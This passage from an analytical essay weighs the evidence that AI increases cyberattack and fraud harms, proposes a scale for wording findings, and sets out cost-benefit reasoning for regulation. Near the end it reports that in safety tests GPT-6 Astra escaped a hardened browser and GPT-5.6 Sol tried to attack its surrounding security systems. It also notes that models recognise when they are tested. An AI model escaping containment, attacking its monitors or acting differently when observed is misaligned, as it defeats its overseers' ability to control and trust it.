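Suppose the records showed that the group tried to break into 40 organisations and succeeded at four. Without AI, the same people might have had time to try only ten. If they had chosen the ten at random and succeeded equally often, they would have got into one, so AI would have added three victims. But they might instead have picked the ten most valuable targets, worked on them more carefully and got into the same four, in which case AI would have saved them labour without adding a victim. To decide between these possibilities, an investigator would need to know how many targets the group had attacked in earlier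 months, how many people worked for it and whether it continued after Anthropic closed its accounts.

A ban is a natural experiment only if the attackers can't easily replace the AI access they lost. The NCSC says that attackers use cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers, so a banned group could resume its attacks within days. Its new provider might keep no records, in which case the activity would appear to stop in Anthropic's data when it had moved elsewhere.

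Totals of accounts banned for misuse don't show how much AI has changed cybercrime. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI for offensive tools, such as malware. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, found little sign on the forums that AI was changing technical crime. Both findings can be true. Anthropic selected accounts because they were engaged in cyberattacks, so its figure doesn't measure how common such use is among criminals. A person who asks AI to write malware might also otherwise have downloaded some from a forum.

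Records from victims can be ambiguous even about the outcome. The FBI said in its notice of 13 November that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. In the copy of the notice in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), dated 19 November, the same attack "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to those systems. An attempted sign-in may do no damage. An assessor who took the number from one version and called it a count of victims could overstate the realised harm by up to 2,250 organisations.

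Security companies see attacks on many customers, but they also profit from alarm. Hughes and colleagues warn that this gives them a reason to present small experiments as a major trend. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on data from more than 625,000 customers, finds that AI helps both attackers and defenders do familiar things faster, and finds limited evidence of entirely new kinds of attack. This agrees with the NCSC's account, even though a more alarming conclusion would have better served Sophos' commercial interests.

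The evidence on cyberattacks also resembles the evidence on fraud, where AI mainly contributed labour. The NCSC says the programs give attackers no new capability, but work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. The FBI goes further, saying that Artex lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks. That is a claim about what the program makes possible. To show that Artex has increased harm, the FBI would need to identify novices who used it to break into networks and could not have done so with the scripts already on the forums.

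### How defenders' AI can hide the effect

Defenders have the same technology. Horne said that AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. An analyst who counts only losses can therefore miss the effect of attackers' AI, as in the earlier example of AI filters.

Suppose AI lets attackers make 30,000 attempts a year instead of 10,000, and lets defenders cut the share that succeed from 1% to 0.35%.

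| Successful attacks per year | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers without AI | 100 | 35 |
| Attackers with AI | 300 | 105 |

If attackers and defenders both adopt AI in the same year, an analyst might see successful attacks rise from 100 to 105. If only defenders had adopted it, there would have been 35. AI as a whole therefore added five successful attacks, while criminals' use of it added 70. The first figure measures the technology's overall effect. The second is more relevant to deciding whether to keep AI from criminals, as long as defenders would have adopted it anyway. Many companies probably would have, because they have always had flaws to fix.

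An analyst should also count what companies spend on defence because of the additional attacks, beyond what they would have spent anyway.

To detect an effect that defenders' work is masking, investigators need the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the damage from each success, preferably by month. The number of attempts is the hardest to measure because different security products record different things, and one program trying 500 addresses on a website could count as one attempt or 500. It would help if researchers kept the same simulated company networks online as decoys, with the same weaknesses, and recorded how often attackers found them, how far the attackers got and whether they behaved like AI. Because the decoys' defences would not improve, a rise in successful break-ins would reflect a change in the attackers.

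Defensive AI can also make the problem look worse, because better detection raises the number of reported breaches. If companies also shut out intruders sooner, each breach does less damage. Japan's count of breaches could therefore rise while a count of money lost falls, and both could be accurate.

The balance between attackers and defenders may not stay even. Martin reports that David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet reliable enough. A company also has to test a software update before installing it, since a faulty one could halt its business, while a criminal loses little when an attack fails. If losses are flat this year, that would therefore be poor evidence that they will remain so.

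### The link between AI-assisted attacks and extra breaches

The table applies the six tests to the claim that attackers' use of AI caused a substantial rise in successful cyberattacks in autumn 2026.

| Test | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Temporality | Criminals used Artex before the October jump in Japan, but breach reports there began rising in July |
| Strength | Japan's reporting rate rose at least 7.8 times, but one supplier breach could account for much of that |
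| Consistency | British and American agencies and security companies describe similar AI-assisted attacks, but the agencies published no counts and may have relied on some of the same incidents |
| Gradient | Most known copies of Artex appeared after the Japanese surge began, and no published data compare breaches in places with more and less AI use |
| Coherence | Attackers' behaviour and the copies of Artex that they controlled fit the claim, while forum posts up to December 2025 showed little technical use of AI |
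| Experiment | The developer withdrew Artex, but other copies spread, so attackers never lost access |

In one respect, this evidence is better than the evidence on fraud, because the suspected cause and the rise in harm came within a few months of each other. It is weakest on whether AI-assisted attacks caused the additional breaches. The agencies have not said how many AI-assisted attacks they know of, and Japan's regulator did not record which of the breaches it counted involved AI.

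A review of Japanese cases could fill much of this gap. Investigators would draw a random sample of 200 of the 830 October reports and a similar sample from the spring. They would check each company's records for when the break-in happened, whether it came through a supplier, which weakness the attackers used and whether there were signs of AI. If 30% of the October sample showed such signs, AI would have been involved in about 250 of the 830 breaches, give or take 50. Even if AI was necessary for all of those, more than 470 of the 723 additional reports would still need another explanation.

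The most informative result would be the number of breaches without signs of AI. If that number stayed at its spring level while AI-assisted breaches rose, AI would be the likely cause of the increase. If it fell as AI-assisted breaches rose, attackers were at least partly replacing older methods with AI. If it also rose several-fold, something else was driving most of the surge, unless investigators were missing attackers' use of AI.

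## How a risk assessment should state its evidence, and when to act on less

Until someone reviews the Japanese breaches in this way, an assessor has to describe a rise that AI may or may not have caused. Vague wording can hide how little the assessor knows. "AI could contribute to data breaches" is true whether the assessor has one test result or ten good studies, and readers may take "linked to AI" to mean anything from a rumour to a proven cause.

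IARC avoids this problem for cancer by sorting agents into groups, such as "probably carcinogenic to humans", according to the strength of the evidence. The scale below takes a similar approach to AI harms, but it is a proposal, not an established standard.

### A scale for wording findings

The table follows an invented voice-cloning model and a scam in which a caller pretends to be a relative who urgently needs money.

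| Level | Minimum evidence | The assessor may write | This would overreach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Capability shown | A repeatable test, with the safeguards, tools and number of attempts stated | "In our tests, the model's imitation of a relative fooled listeners in 45 of 50 calls." | "The model is fuelling phone fraud." |
| 2. Uplift shown | A randomised comparison with a named baseline, precise enough to exclude no effect | "Callers with the model succeeded twice as often as callers without it (95% interval 1.4 to 3.0 times)." | "The model doubles phone fraud." |
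| 3. Adoption observed | Direct evidence that offenders use AI, such as seized devices or company logs | "Police found the model on devices from 12 of 40 gangs." | "AI is behind 30% of these scams." |
| 4. Association with harm observed | Separate measures of AI use and losses in comparable groups, with AI use coming first | "Losses rose by 30% in regions where gangs used the model and by 20% elsewhere." | "The model raised losses by 10 percentage points." |
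| 5. Causation supported by several designs | At least two designs whose likely errors differ, and tests of the main rival explanations | "Two studies with different weaknesses indicate that the model raises losses from this scam." | "These victims lost their money because of the model." |
| 6. Share of harm estimated | Estimates of AI's effect, its use, the extra attempts and displacement, each with a range | "We estimate that 5% to 15% of losses would not have occurred without AI voices." | "Banning this model would prevent 5% to 15% of losses." |

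The uplift figure comes from a trial in which 400 callers each rang one volunteer and tried to obtain a security code. Callers with the model succeeded in 60 of 200 calls, and callers without it in 30 of 200. The volunteers had no money at stake and no bank to stop a payment, so the trial can't show that the model doubles fraud.

The 12 gangs are 30% of those the police caught, but they may make more or fewer calls than the others. Some of their victims would have believed an ordinary voice too.

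To get from association to causation, the assessor needs studies that could have found no effect. In one, losses rise by 12% more among speakers of a language the model has just learned than among speakers of similar languages. In another, losses fall by 8% in a month when the developer switches off voice cloning. Cheque thefts don't change in either case, which counts against a general change in reporting. Even then, the assessor can't tell which victims would have kept their money without AI. A ban may also prevent a smaller share of the losses than AI caused, because gangs could switch to another model.

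Evidence can arrive out of order. Police may find criminals using a model before anyone has run an uplift trial, so an assessor should report the evidence at each level and name any gaps. The scale covers only claims about rates of harm. In the Philadelphia case, investigators could be confident that AI had caused one false tip without knowing whether it had made false tips more common.

Null results need the same care. An assessor could write that the laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant effect but could not exclude a 2.6-fold improvement. Writing that AI does not help novices would claim more than the trial showed.

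### What company policies and EU law require

AI companies' safety policies call for action at the bottom of this scale. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with a "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

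In August 2026, OpenAI applied this policy to GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had a Critical capability. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. In further tests, Astra escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model was Critical but that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI released it two days later.

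OpenAI had also paused some training in response to the Hugging Face break-in, which involved other models. But the Critical rating was based on tests and expert assessments of what Astra could do, which is evidence at the first level.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the thresholds that companies use for cyberattacks. It criticises their reliance on yes-or-no cut-offs, undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and unclear baselines. A few companies have used numbers. Magic, which develops AI for coding, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity, but the company later removed it.

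Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, diagrams that link variables and give probabilities for how each affects the next. The variables might include a model's skill, the number of attackers and the quality of defences. A company could then set a threshold, such as a 5% chance that its model adds more than $1 billion to yearly losses. If a new test raised the estimated chance from 3% to 7%, the company would have to act.

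This shows how uncertain the assessor is, but the result is only as reliable as its inputs. Experts in the ransomware exercise described earlier disagreed widely about some of those inputs.

European law sets a low standard of causal evidence for reporting AI incidents. Under *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), part of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report a serious incident once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". They have at most 15 days from learning of the incident. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

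An indirect link between an AI system and a harm is enough, according to draft guidance the European Commission (2025) published for consultation. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the example of an AI system's incorrect medical analysis that harms a patient only after a clinician makes a decision based on it.

A low standard suits this duty because one of its purposes is to give authorities early warning. But later counting the reports as harms caused by AI would probably overstate the total, since some of the likely links will turn out to be false.

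The duty on high-risk systems probably has little practical effect yet, because the EU postponed its rules for these systems in 2026. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the law lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Fraud and cyberattacks more often involve general-purpose models. The rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. They include a separate duty to report serious incidents involving the models that pose the greatest risks. Neither reporting duty requires a company to measure whether AI has raised the rate of a harm.

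### Proof and decision

Someone deciding whether to act has to consider how much harm a mistake would do, as well as how strong the evidence is. Hill made this point at the end of his 1965 lecture. He thought slight evidence could justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because little harm would follow if the suspicion proved false, and fair evidence could justify replacing an industrial oil that probably caused cancer. But he wanted very strong evidence before anyone made people give up cigarettes or the fats and sugar they liked. He also warned that people shouldn't ignore what is already known just because scientific knowledge is always incomplete.

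Suppose losses from the family emergency scam have risen by $100 million a year. The assessor has evidence of an association and thinks there is a 30% chance that AI caused the increase. Requiring voice-cloning companies to check that a speaker has consented would halve any losses due to AI. If AI is the cause, the rule saves $50 million a year, and if not, it saves nothing. The expected saving is therefore:

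30% × $100 million × 50% = $15 million

The rule is worth adopting if it costs no more than $15 million a year, including the cost to people who use voice cloning honestly. This calculation doesn't account for who bears the costs, which may also matter. More generally, a measure is justified if the probability that AI is the cause is at least the measure's cost divided by what it would save if AI were the cause.

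| Yearly cost of the rule | Probability of causation needed |
| --- | --- |
| $1 million | 2% |
| $5 million | 10% |
| $15 million | 30% |
| $40 million | 80% |

Some measures work whatever the cause, so nobody has to settle what AI contributed before using them. If banks held unusual payments for a day, they might halve the extra losses, saving up to $50 million, whether the caller used an AI voice or an ordinary one.

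An assessor can also calculate what better evidence is worth. The consent rule costs $20 million, so it is not worth adopting on a 30% chance that AI was the cause. But suppose a study could establish for certain whether it was. There is a 30% chance that the study would find AI responsible, and the rule would then save $30 million after its cost. The study is therefore worth up to $9 million (30% of $30 million), provided the results arrive in time to be used.

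### Should regulators wait for evidence of harm?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Some researchers and policymakers want evidence of marginal risk before governments restrict AI. Their case is strongest when a rule is expensive and hard to repeal. If the rise in scam losses came from better reporting, the consent rule would burden honest users without protecting anyone, and that is the more likely outcome if there is a 30% chance that AI is the cause. Evidence of marginal risk also helps to direct spending. If criminals can cause a harm just as easily without AI, the money spent on it might prevent more damage elsewhere.

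In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell object that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. Too high a standard also discourages companies from looking for harm. Suppose an AI company thinks there is a 30% chance that studying its own logs would reveal harm and lead to a rule costing it $20 million. The study's expected cost is $6 million plus the cost of the research, so the company is financially better off not running it.

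Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell conclude that regulation should aim first to produce evidence. Their proposals include incident reporting, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection. People who want proof of marginal risk have good reason to support such rules, because little of that proof can exist without companies' data. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend studying AI's effects on mental health through real-world trials and gradual release, as in drug development.

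While the evidence is still coming in, governments can reasonably start with cheap measures against harms like fraud, which are frequent and mostly recoverable, and wait for at least an association between the capability and losses before imposing expensive ones. Regulators could apply stricter rules to companies that withhold their data, so that companies benefit less from a lack of evidence. Waiting for an association fails when a harm might kill thousands of people the first time it happens.

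### Harms that have not happened yet

Evidence at the top four levels of the scale may not exist until it is too late to prevent a pandemic started with AI's help, because nobody can observe an association with harm before there are victims. A decision to prevent the first case therefore has to rest mainly on tests of capability and uplift, and on what is known about people who want to cause such harm.

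The absence of past catastrophes is weak reassurance. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as an upper limit on *p* when no events have occurred, which they call the rule of three.

The rule applies to safety tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI ran tests in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. If there had been 100 tests, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 300 attempts in 10,000 similar tasks. The rate could be higher in ordinary use if Astra recognised the tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they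 are being tested.

The historical record provides even less information. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used AI to start a pandemic in the four years since ChatGPT's release. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a rate of up to 0.75 pandemics a year, or a 53% chance of at least one in any given year. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years without such an event. The true risk is surely much lower than the limit, but the evidence for that comes from knowledge of biology and of would-be attackers.

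Even a long record would be a poor guide, because the rule assumes that conditions stay the same. If the models of 2024 could not help a novice make a virus, the lack of attacks that year is almost no evidence about a model that can. A model that gains an ability attackers lacked removes one of the barriers that may have prevented a catastrophe. Capability evidence therefore deserves more weight here than it does for fraud, where a positive test is little evidence of harm already under way.

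Several companies acted on such evidence in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. They released models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The null result of the later laboratory trial doesn't show that the companies were wrong, because the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit and the safeguards were a small burden compared with the harm of a pandemic.

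Some companies now propose that developers should have to argue for a model's safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of sufficiently capable models make "a strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. However, Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if competitors don't. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before companies continue the largest training runs, but treats the rigorous arguments used in aviation and nuclear power as a distant goal.

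### Does this justify acting on any fear?

The obvious objection is that if regulators can act without evidence of harm, they can act on any fear. Someone could imagine a disaster costing $1,000 trillion, give it a one-in-a-million chance, and conclude that preventing it is worth $1 billion. No one could prove the probability wrong. Companies' policies are open to a similar complaint. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A badly designed test can't rule anything out, so on this principle poor testing could justify almost any restriction.

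Someone who calls for action on weaker evidence should still have to describe each step from the model to the harm, and show either that the model can perform its part or that well-designed tests leave real doubt. Before running a test, they should state which result would rule the danger out. They should also show that the proposed measure would interrupt one of the steps, and account for its downsides, including any protection that people would lose. Delaying Astra, for example, also delayed its use by defenders looking for flaws in their own software. An imagined disaster with no demonstrated step would not meet these requirements, however severe it was supposed to be.

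Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event, so assessors still need judgement. But they can calculate how high the probability would have to be to justify acting. Suppose delaying a model by a month costs $100 million, and the safeguards added in that time would halve the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The delay is worthwhile if the original chance is above 0.2%. Experts who disagree about the exact risk may still agree on whether it exceeds that figure.

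By the same reasoning, a permanent ban would need a much stronger case, because its downsides would be far greater and a few weeks of further testing might remove much of the doubt.
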